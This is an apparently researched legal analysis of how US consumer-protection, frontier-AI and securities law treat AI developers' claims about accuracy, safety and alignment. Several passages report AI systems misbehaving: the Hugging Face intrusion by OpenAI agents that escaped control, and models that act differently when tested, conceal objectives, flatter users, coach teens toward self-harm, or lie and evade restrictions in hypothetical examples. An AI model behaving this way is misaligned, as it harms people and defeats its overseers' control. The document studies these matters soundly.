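Sayyed thinks much of the marketing the FTC quotes is puffery. Nobody can test whether a chatbot is a "thinking partner", and he doubts that such slogans amount to a promise about how a company trains its models. He wants outside evidence, such as surveys, that consumers infer that promise from each company's advertising. The proposal instead attributes one implied promise to a whole industry, although the companies advertise differently. xAI's term "truth-seeking" comes closer than "thinking partner" to a claim about an objective.

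The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major AI providers tell the public and concluded that the FTC may have no viable basis for bringing cases under the proposal. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, contrasts the proposal with the agency's earlier AI cases, which involved companies' deceptive claims about their products.

As Sayyed notes, the figure on fact-checking shows that people rely on AI answers, but not what they believe about training. Someone who accepts a recipe without checking it may trust the chatbot, or may not mind if the dish turns out badly.

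Consumers may also expect companies to obey the law, a central argument in EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). If a state prohibits discrimination by AI systems, EPIC argues, a reasonable person expects companies to comply and does not feel deceived when they do. EPIC cites a poll in which 75 percent of people supported making companies prove that their AI systems do not discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The poll has a weakness similar to that of the FTC's figure, because it measures what people want companies to do rather than what they think companies are doing.

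The FTC's best argument is that users cannot see how a company trained its model. A shopper can compare two vacuum cleaners at home, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may never find out that the answer was slanted. Sayyed agrees that hidden differences between what companies promise and what they design can deceive consumers, but he would have the FTC prove in each case what the company promised, what consumers expected and that the expectation mattered. He also suggests that the agency use its power to demand reports from companies to find out whether such slanting happens before it adopts a policy.

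### What does "accurate" mean?

Accuracy is easy to define for a system that looks for tumors in scans, since doctors can check its answers against later diagnoses, but harder to define for a chatbot that gives marriage advice. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, make this point in a joint filing, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They accept that individual facts in a chatbot's answer can be right or wrong, but argue that calling the whole model "accurate" makes no more sense than calling a search engine's algorithm accurate.

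They also object that there is no neutral model for a developer to depart from. A language model first learns statistical patterns from a huge amount of text. At that stage it answers questions poorly and may keep writing long after it should have stopped. The developer then trains it further, often by asking people which of several answers they prefer. Somebody has to choose these raters, write their instructions and decide what counts as a good answer. The law firm ZwillGen makes a similar criticism in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), attributing the proposal to a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how companies build AI systems.

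This is a good objection to treating every departure from raw training data as a distortion, but a company can still deceive people about its choices. Although no newspaper can choose its stories neutrally, one that takes money for coverage is lying if it says it doesn't.

In decisions about people, reducing bias can make a system more accurate. The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. An employer who wanted the best candidates would have received better recommendations after LinkedIn corrected for this. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* claims more generally that removing bias makes AI systems "more accurate, not less". That is not true of every adjustment. A developer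 who changed scores until every group had the same average could make them better or worse predictors of job performance, depending on what caused the original difference. The FTC would need evidence about the particular system.

Sayyed proposes limiting the theory to facts an investigator can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named, stayed within a limit the company announced, or avoided data it had promised not to use. Such cases would resemble the FTC's existing ones, and the agency would not have to decide what the best marriage advice is.

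### The First Amendment

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the policy to a hypothetical one for newspapers. A federal agency would announce that newspapers claim to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer. The groups think courts would reject this at once and should reject the AI policy too.

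They rely heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court reasoned that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to display and how. The Court added that the government may not correct what it sees as bias in private speech. The ACLU argues that developers make comparable choices when they decide what a model should say. *Moody* did not settle whether choices about training an AI model receive the same protection, and Justice Barrett raised AI as an open question in a separate opinion.

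The critics also accuse the FTC of taking a political side. The FTC's examples involve "equity", historical injustices and left-wing ideology. Public Knowledge and its co-authors connect these examples to an earlier executive order on government purchases of AI, which listed critical race theory and "transgenderism" among the ideas the administration objects to. They warn that a future Commission could use the same theory against models whose answers on vaccines or climate science it disliked.

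The FTC can reply that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and that companies would remain free to train models however they like if they describe them honestly. This reply is strong in the case of the travel chatbot, and it would also be strong if a company advertised a model as politically neutral when its own records showed that it had trained the model to favor one party. Even Public Knowledge and its co-authors accept that the agency has authority over AI companies' marketing claims.

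The reply is weaker where the company never made such a claim and the FTC has to infer one from the sale of a chatbot. The agency would then be close to judging the answers themselves. Required disclosures raise a further problem, because the government can generally compel a business to state only plain, uncontroversial facts. A disclosure such as "We favor hotels that pay us" would probably qualify. According to Sayyed, the FTC would be in a much weaker legal position if it made a company say that its model puts ideology ahead of the user.

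### Can Section 5 override state AI laws?

The FTC also argues that Section 5 overrides some state laws on AI. Its example is a Colorado law, revised in 2026, that can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products. Part of the dispute is about disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others even if nobody intended it. The FTC thinks a company might make its system less accurate to avoid liability for such an impact (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* reports that the agency released a separate statement on disparate impact in August.

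Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. The FTC Act does not expressly override state AI laws, so the FTC relies on implied preemption. Courts can find implied preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The FTC writes that a state law requiring a company to deceive consumers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

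That is probably right, but it is doubtful that Colorado's law requires deception. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and adjusts the rankings to reduce a gap between men and women. It could comply with Colorado's law by making the adjustment, and with Section 5 by telling employers about it. The FTC says that adequate disclosure can prevent deception. Sayyed therefore argues that the two laws don't conflict under the agency's own reasoning, and that the burden of disclosing is not enough to create a conflict. The FTC would have a much better argument against a state law that required the adjustment and prohibited the company from mentioning it.

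Another weakness is that the document is a policy statement, which explains how an agency plans to use its powers but creates no new duties. BCLP (2026) describes such statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The 1983 Policy Statement on Deception is not binding either, but it drew on decades of decisions. The new theory has no comparable record, and the ACLU calls it unprecedented to treat compliance with nondiscrimination laws as deception.

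Courts would not have to defer to the FTC on either question. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it gave little weight to an agency's view on preemption that had not gone through the usual rulemaking process. The FTC did invite comments, but a binding rule on deception requires more, including advance notice and informal hearings. EPIC adds that Congress has considered blocking state AI laws but has so far declined to.

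The agency has better support for the narrower claim that obeying state law does not excuse deception. In 1976, a federal appeals court held that the FTC could find the catalog company Spiegel in violation of Section 5 even if its conduct was proper under Illinois law. Sayyed recommends that the FTC keep this point and delete the rest of its discussion of preemption. The Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that some state AI laws threaten free speech, but urges the agency to be restrained about its own authority.

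The proposal could still affect states and companies without a court ruling. In March, before the FTC published it, the think tank TechFreedom (2026) warned that states might accept such a statement and stop enforcing their laws or passing new ones. It quoted Ferguson's own earlier criticism of agencies that announce "de facto rules" through supposedly nonbinding policy statements. Companies may also prefer to avoid a federal investigation even if they think they would win. Ferguson made much the same point about Rytr when he opposed the order that the FTC later canceled.

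A court would probably reach the preemption question only if a state enforced its law and the company raised Section 5 as a defense, or if someone sued to block the law. Other states are probably following the issue too, since Colorado's attorney general joined those of 19 other states and the District of Columbia in the Massachusetts Attorney General's comment on the proposal, *Notice of Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026).

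## Do the new frontier AI laws ban false safety statements directly?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that directly bans some false statements about AI safety. The laws apply to frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) and cover only catastrophic risks. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

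The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains two bans:

- A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk.
- A large frontier developer may not make such a statement about whether it is following its own frontier AI framework.

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies and how it uses outside evaluators.

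A company is a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

New York's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat both bans almost word for word. The three laws differ mainly in their dates, penalties and audits:

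| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements banned from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Published framework required from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
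| Maximum penalty, each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

Illinois does not require a framework until a year after its bans begin. But a developer that already publishes a framework to comply with California's law could probably violate the Illinois ban during 2027 by lying about whether it follows that framework.

### The good-faith exception

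None of the bans applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose biologists spend months testing a model, the developer announces that it can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and someone later finds a trick that gets the instructions out of it. The exception would probably protect the developer even though the announcement was wrong. If the developer had sincerely believed the same thing without running any tests, it would have a much weaker defense.

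This makes the standard closer to negligence than to scienter. It is still more lenient than the FTC's test, under which an honest, careful mistake can be deceptive.

California's legislators added the exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million while narrowing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's legislators broadened their ban in one way. An earlier version, reproduced by CounselStack, prohibited only statements that a developer "knowingly" made in or about the documents the law required. The current version also covers a careless statement in an interview. However, the earlier version expressly covered omissions, and the current one does not. A half-truth can still be misleading, but a company that says nothing about a risk probably doesn't violate this ban.

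### What a regulator no longer has to prove

Unlike the FTC or the SEC, an attorney general who uses one of the new laws does not have to show that a false statement mattered to customers or investors. The law can apply even if the statement appears only in a technical report that neither group would read.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power to its alignment team fits poorly into Florida's consumer case. But if a large developer made a similar pledge today for a team that works on keeping AI under human control, it would arguably count under the new frontier AI laws as a statement about managing catastrophic risk. The attorney general would still have to show that the pledge was false or misleading when the company made it.

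The statement must also be "materially" false or misleading, and SB 53 does not define that word. A court would have to decide to whom the statement must matter. The court would most likely choose the public and the government, because the legislature wrote in the law's findings that both need accurate information from developers.

The attorney general can also seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, even if it has said nothing false. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse that failure. If a developer promises in its framework to get outside testing before every release, the attorney general needs to prove only that the developer released a model without that testing.

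For each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the unredacted version for five years. An attorney general who obtained that version could compare it with the published one.

Such records may be hard to get. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report violations. Illinois will go further in 2028, when large developers must hire auditors with no financial interest in them and give those auditors the unredacted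 documents. Each audit report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy.

### What the laws leave out

In California and Illinois, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that does one of three things:

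- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" therefore falls outside both laws. Even if a chatbot contributed to 100 suicides, each would normally be a separate incident. Advertising a false hallucination rate for hospital software, as Texas accused Pieces Technologies of doing, would also fall outside both laws.

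The laws also don't cover some developers. SB 53 doesn't apply to a company that never uses more than 10^26 operations on a model, however dangerous its models are. More efficient training could put very capable models below that threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the threshold.

It is illegal for a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue to lie about catastrophic risk, but all three laws penalize only large developers. California's attorney general might still be able to sue a smaller one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any unlawful business practice.

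Vague marketing probably does not violate these laws either. They do not mention puffery, but a court is unlikely to find that "we take safety seriously" is materially false. Customers and competitors cannot sue for the penalties, even when a false statement is specific.

### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might be capable enough to help someone cause significant harm.

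The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal safety advisers had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. But the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

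Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on indirect ones.

If the ambiguity is real, it would help OpenAI more against a charge of lying than against a charge of breaking its framework. The good-faith exception would protect a company's statement that it followed its own rules if it read them honestly and reasonably. But a court deciding whether OpenAI complied would have to decide what the framework required. If the safety report changed the rules instead of explaining them, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification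 within 30 days.

OpenAI's lack of a definitive test matters less under this law than it would under the FTC's substantiation rule, because California would have to prove a violation and could not win just by showing that OpenAI's evidence was weak.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would not confirm or deny an investigation. His office does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

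### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a second allegation, that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

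The assurance about oversight is a claim about process, and the state can check it against OpenAI's monitoring records. The gap between 80 and 27 is harder to use as evidence of deception, because a company has no general duty to publish every failure. It would be good evidence if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list.

On the first page of its complaint, the state cites the Unfair Competition Law and California's public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law has advantages for this case. It covers unfair and fraudulent practices as well as unlawful ones, so the state does not have to connect its claims to a catastrophic risk. The state can also ask for restitution and the surrender of profits. The penalty is only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could itself count as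 an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53. A state emergency official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but the ban on false statements does not require such harm. If OpenAI misdescribed its controls on models that can hack, the statement could violate SB 53 even though nobody was hurt, because a large enough cyberattack is a catastrophic risk.

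The case also shows how much an attorney general depends on the company's cooperation. The state complained that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

### Using published frameworks in ordinary deception cases

All three laws, including New York's (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026), leave other legal remedies in place. A framework published to comply with SB 53 could therefore become evidence in a case under a different statute, in a state with no frontier AI law. In August 2026, fifteen attorneys general wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They said OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws, and told it to preserve its safety policies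 and its records about public statements on the attack.

Consumers would have trouble with such a case because few of them read frameworks. The case would be easier if the company had advertised that it follows strict published safety rules, since buyers might care about that claim without reading the rules. Investors are more likely to read a framework closely, and they could compare it with a prospectus that describes the company's safeguards. Illinois's audit reports could be especially useful to investors, because an auditor may find departures from the framework that outsiders could not see.

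### Will companies make vaguer promises?

Each developer writes its own framework, and the more precise the framework is, the easier it is to detect a violation. An attorney general can check a promise such as "Outside experts will test every model for at least 500 hours," but "We will carry out appropriate testing" commits the company to very little. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an early draft of SB 53 did not prescribe particular standards for these plans, and the final law mainly lists the subjects they must address.

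Companies might also say less outside their frameworks. In the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that liability for misleading statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since staying silent in interviews and blog posts would be safer than speaking candidly.

The penalties are small enough to make this less worrying. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The good-faith exception also protects careful warnings that turn out to be wrong, and a large developer can't stay completely silent because it must publish its assessments and their results. The worry is stronger for frameworks, because the exception does not cover a failure to follow one. A company's lawyers may reasonably advise it to remove any promise it might not keep,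 and SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the change and a justification.

Vague wording also carries legal risk, since the FTC can hold a company to every reasonable reading of an ambiguous claim. No court has decided whether the same rule applies to the word "misleading" in the frontier AI laws. If it does, a developer could not safely publish a framework that sounds strict and later rely on a weaker reading of it.

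Legislators could also require more precise promises. New York already requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. In May 2026, New York state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which would set minimum standards for the frameworks.

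## Would a claim that a model is "safe" or "aligned" meet the legal tests?

The answer depends mainly on how specific the claim is. The six sample claims below range from a slogan to a measured result. The first comes from OpenAI, and the second and sixth closely resemble other OpenAI statements. The third resembles Anthropic's description of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The fourth and fifth are invented. The examples attribute all six claims to Fernway, a fictional developer whose test results are also invented.

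| Claim | Kind | Likely puffery? | Who is most likely to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety is core to our mission" | Statement of values | Yes | States |
| "Safe for teenagers by default" | Safety claim | No | States, the FTC, parents |
| "Our most aligned model yet" | Alignment claim | Probably, unless figures appear beside it | The FTC |
| "Refuses 99% of harmful requests" | Safety claim with a number | No | The FTC, states, business customers, competitors |
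| "Tested under our safety framework before release" | Process claim | No | States with frontier AI laws, investors |
| "We will spend a fifth of our computing power on alignment" | Process claim about the future | No | Investors |

### "Safety is core to our mission"

Florida's complaint quotes a passage in which OpenAI defines safety as "enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". That definition could cover almost any work on a product, so a regulator would struggle to prove the sentence false. The best evidence would be internal messages in which executives called the mission a marketing device, because these would show that the company did not hold the view it expressed.

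A court would probably treat the slogan as puffery under both the consumer test and the investor test. A slogan about safety can be too vague for investors to rely on even if safety matters a great deal to what the company is worth. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, for example, describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand and warns that a failure could damage business customers' trust. Investors would have a better case if Fernway had repeated the slogan next to favorable incident figures, as Massey Energy did with its injury rate.

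### "Safe for teenagers by default"

This claim implies that a teenager who opens an account and changes nothing gets a version that is safe for teenagers. It is harder to defend than OpenAI's actual advertisement, which says only that ChatGPT "helps" keep teenagers safe.

Investigators could open test accounts and also ask Fernway how many teenagers receive the wrong settings. Suppose a million teenagers use its chatbot and its age-estimation software correctly identifies 90 percent of them as teenagers. The other 100,000 get the adult version, so the claim is misleading for them even if the teen version never gives a harmful answer.

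A product can be "safe" without being perfectly harmless. A reasonable parent knows that a child may read something upsetting, but would not expect a safe chatbot to coach the child in self-harm. A court would therefore have to consider how often the product fails and how badly. Uncertainty about exactly what "safe" means doesn't make the claim puffery, and the FTC presumes that safety claims are material.

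States are already suing over claims that a model is safe. On October 14, 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight state courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said the company "claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to commit suicide. OpenAI pointed to its age-specific protections and said that "no system can be perfect".

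Investors would have a harder case than parents, because in most private suits they would have to prove scienter.

### "Our most aligned model yet"

Fernway compares the new model only with its own earlier ones, so the claim does not literally mean that the new model is aligned. The claim could be true of a model that deceived users in 5 percent of conversations if the previous one did so in 10 percent. But the claim implies that Fernway measured alignment in some way and that the new model did better.

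Suppose Fernway's old model lied in 4 percent of test conversations and the new one lies in 2 percent, but the new model tries to get around its restrictions in 3 percent of tests, up from 1 percent. Fernway could call either model the more aligned one, depending on which fault it considers worse. If it published only the figures for lying, it would leave out unfavorable results, much as POM did.

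Fernway's best defense is that the claim is puffery. Many consumers don't know what "aligned" means, and the Ninth Circuit thought even "easiest" was too subjective to test. The defense is weaker if the claim appears above a chart of test scores, because readers would take it as a summary of the chart. It is also weaker in a brochure for software engineers, who are more likely to know the term.

Under *Omnicare*, investors would probably have to treat the claim as an opinion and show that Fernway did not believe it or lacked the basis the claim implied. Competitors have little reason to sue, because the claim is not about their products.

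### "Refuses 99% of harmful requests"

A precise percentage implies that somebody ran a test. Suppose Fernway's staff wrote 1,000 harmful requests and the model refused 990. Those requests are not a random sample of real ones, and they may leave out the tricks that work best. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere between about 98.2 and 99.5 percent.

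People can also try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

Fernway's figure could therefore be right for single requests but mislead buyers who think the model stops 99 percent of people with harmful plans. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance of success could be higher for someone who learns from each refusal, or lower for someone who repeats the same request. Fernway could avoid much of this problem by naming the version it tested, describing the requests and stating how many attempts it allowed.

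This claim exposes Fernway to more kinds of lawsuit than most of the others. The FTC could argue either that the number is false or that the test does not support it. A business that built the chatbot into its own product could sue under state law or its contract. A competitor that lost customers could sue under the Lanham Act. Investors could also sue, and the safe harbor for forecasts would not protect the claim because it is a statement of past fact.

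### "Tested under our safety framework before release"

Suppose Fernway's framework requires five tests, but the company ran only four and then trained the model for three more weeks before releasing it. A claim that Fernway tested the model under its framework might be literally true, because it did test a version of the model. But a reasonable reader would expect Fernway to have run every required test on the version it released, and would probably assume that the model passed.

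Dated records and version numbers would show which tests Fernway ran and on which versions of the model. This is the easiest of the six claims to disprove because nobody would have to measure how safe the model is. The FTC might need a consumer survey to show that readers take the claim to mean the model passed.

The hard part of a consumer case is proving materiality. A state could avoid this by suing under SB 53 or a similar law if Fernway is a frontier developer and the tests concern catastrophic risk. If the statement appeared in a prospectus, investors could also sue under Section 11 without proving intent. They would have to show that a missing test was important, for example because it could force Fernway to withdraw its main product.

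### "We will spend a fifth of our computing power on alignment"

As with OpenAI's 2023 pledge, much depends on whether Fernway meant to keep the promise when it made it. If Fernway approved a budget that same week giving the alignment team 3 percent, that would be strong evidence of deception, but a chip shortage a year later would suggest an honest change of plan. The wording also leaves open what counts as alignment work and whether the fifth applies to computers Fernway acquires later.

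Investors have more reason than customers to care about this claim because computing power is so expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If a company with commitments that large pledged one-fifth of its computing, it could have $160 billion less computing for serving customers or building more capable models.

But investors might not lose money if the company broke the pledge, because it would have more computers for profitable work and its shares might rise. Private investors can recover damages only if they lost money, so their case would depend on news of the broken pledge hurting the company's reputation or leading to an investigation. Outside an initial public offering, the safe harbor might also protect the pledge, though it would not protect a statement of present fact such as "We have reserved a fifth of our computers".

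### Can anyone prove that a model isn't aligned?

Researchers have no agreed measure of alignment. They may test whether a model is honest, follows instructions or resists misuse, and improving one of these can worsen another. ZwillGen points out that models tend to flatter users because users like validation. Training a model to contradict users when they are wrong makes it more honest but less agreeable.

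If a company defends a claim that its model is the most aligned by saying nobody can measure alignment, it implies that it had no evidence for the claim. The FTC can win a case over a factual claim on that basis alone. The company would then have to argue that the claim was too vague to be factual, which is less convincing if it also publishes alignment scores. ZwillGen argues that the FTC already has a workable standard in the substantiation rule and doesn't need to decide which output is best. Investors cannot rely on that rule and would usually have to prove that the claim was false or misleading.

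Test results may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. A model that recognizes a test could behave better during it, and Anthropic has warned investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives. This makes an alignment claim harder both to disprove and to support. The FTC objected when Workado advertised results from tests on academic writing to people checking marketing copy. It could object for the same reason if a developer knew that its model acted differently in tests and advertised the test score without disclosing the difference.

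Records of real conversations and incidents involving the advertised version would be better evidence than more tests of the same kind. But a failure after release doesn't show that the company knew about the fault when it made the claim, so investors who have to prove scienter could still lose their suit.

### Warnings, reliance and harm to outsiders

A company's warnings may correct a misleading impression for one audience but not another. Ortutay reports that risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's first public filing. In a private suit by investors, the company might use the "truth on the market" defense, arguing that a false statement cannot have inflated a share price if traders already had the correct information.

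Parents choosing a chatbot do not read securities filings, so those 93 pages would do little to change an advertisement's net impression. The FTC might even use them as evidence that the company knew about a risk its advertising left out.

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and a company that advertises its "most aligned" model probably expects the phrase to attract customers. It could attract a business that plans to let an AI agent read its email and make payments, because a misaligned agent could do serious damage with that access. Other buyers, such as a person who wants help with a spreadsheet, may not care about alignment, and the company could try to rebut the presumption with a survey of its customers. In securities cases, courts presume that investors in widely traded shares relied on the market price, but a company can defeat that presumption by proving that its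 statement had no effect on the price.

A more serious limit is that an unsafe model may hurt people who never bought it or saw its advertising. The FTC could still sue on behalf of misled buyers, because deception doesn't require proof of injury. But refunds would be based on what the buyers paid. If 10,000 customers each paid $20 for an AI agent that then did $50 million of damage to a hospital's computers, full refunds would total $200,000, and none of it would go to the hospital.

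Outsiders generally need a different kind of legal claim. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a class action over the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unauthorized computer access, so they do not need to show that OpenAI's advertising misled anyone.

### When is a research paper or an essay commercial speech?

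The First Amendment gives commercial speech less protection than other speech. The main test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. A court first asks whether the speech concerns a lawful activity and is not misleading. If it fails either condition, the government may prohibit it. Otherwise, the government must show that:

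- it has a substantial interest in restricting the speech;
- the restriction directly advances that interest;
- the restriction is no more extensive than necessary.

A deceptive advertisement therefore loses at the first step. The harder question is whether a statement outside an advertisement is commercial speech at all.

California's Supreme Court defined commercial speech broadly in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had responded to reports of bad conditions in its Asian suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky sued under the state's consumer laws, alleging that Nike had made false statements about wages and safety. The court ruled 4–3 that Nike's statements were commercial speech because the company was making factual claims about its own business to likely customers, or people who might influence them, to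 promote sales.

The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Nike then settled for $1.5 million. The California ruling still matters for AI because many leading developers are based in the state, but it does not bind federal courts interpreting the First Amendment.

A system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities, tests and risks, could be commercial speech under *Kasky*. Fernway sells the model, business customers may read the card before buying, and the card contains facts about Fernway's own product. But researchers and governments also read system cards, which often include unflattering results and do not look like advertisements. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the US Supreme Court considered whether the speech was in the form of an advertisement, mentioned a product and had an economic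 motive. A court applying *Bolger* could reasonably decide that a system card is commercial speech or that it is not.

A research paper is further from advertising. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a drug maker sued a competitor over a journal article that reported lower death rates among premature infants who received the competitor's drug. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the suit, reasoning that scientists, not courts, should settle disputes over conclusions drawn from accurately described data on a contested question. The decision would not protect invented data, nor would it protect Fernway if it advertised a paper's cautious result as proof that its model is safe.

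An executive's essay about whether AI could destroy humanity is mostly political and scientific argument, which the First Amendment strongly protects. But if the executive adds that Fernway tests every model for three months before release, a court could treat that sentence as commercial speech under *Kasky*, even in an essay about public policy.

The dissenters in *Kasky* thought such rules would distort public debate. Nike could be liable for an honest mistake in its reply to critics, even though the Constitution fully protected their honest mistakes about its factories. The same concern applies to what AI developers say about the risks of their models. The majority answered that a company can check facts about its own business more easily than anyone else. That is a good reason to hold Fernway to its statement about three months of testing, but a weaker reason to hold it strictly to a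 claim about alignment, which even Fernway may be unable to verify.

The dispute matters most for honest or careless errors. The First Amendment generally does not protect fraud, so an executive who knowingly lied to investors about the tests could not avoid liability by putting the lie in an essay.

### Can the FTC enforce voluntary safety commitments?

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight safety principles at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models internally and externally for certain risks and to publicly report the models' capabilities and limitations. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argued that the FTC could enforce these promises as ordinary statements to consumers, and that states could do the same under their own laws, though many people called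 the promises unenforceable.

The firm relied on earlier privacy cases. The FTC had sued many companies for falsely claiming to follow the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programs, which governed transfers of personal data from the European Union to the United States. Joining was voluntary, but a company's claim that it complied had to be true. The FTC had also challenged false claims about following the advertising industry's own rules.

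In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the FTC began by holding companies to their privacy policies and gradually developed broader standards through settlements. The FTC could develop AI safety standards the same way, although courts would have reviewed few of them.

The comparison with privacy has limits. Customers have a more obvious reason to care about a privacy promise, which concerns their own data, than about a promise to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, which protects everyone, including people who never use the model. Kelley Drye also acknowledged that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies some leeway. And a promise to the president is not necessarily a statement to consumers, although some of the companies repeated the commitments on their own websites.

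The FTC told companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. That warning mainly concerned customers' data, and the agency has not yet brought a case over the 2023 safety commitments.

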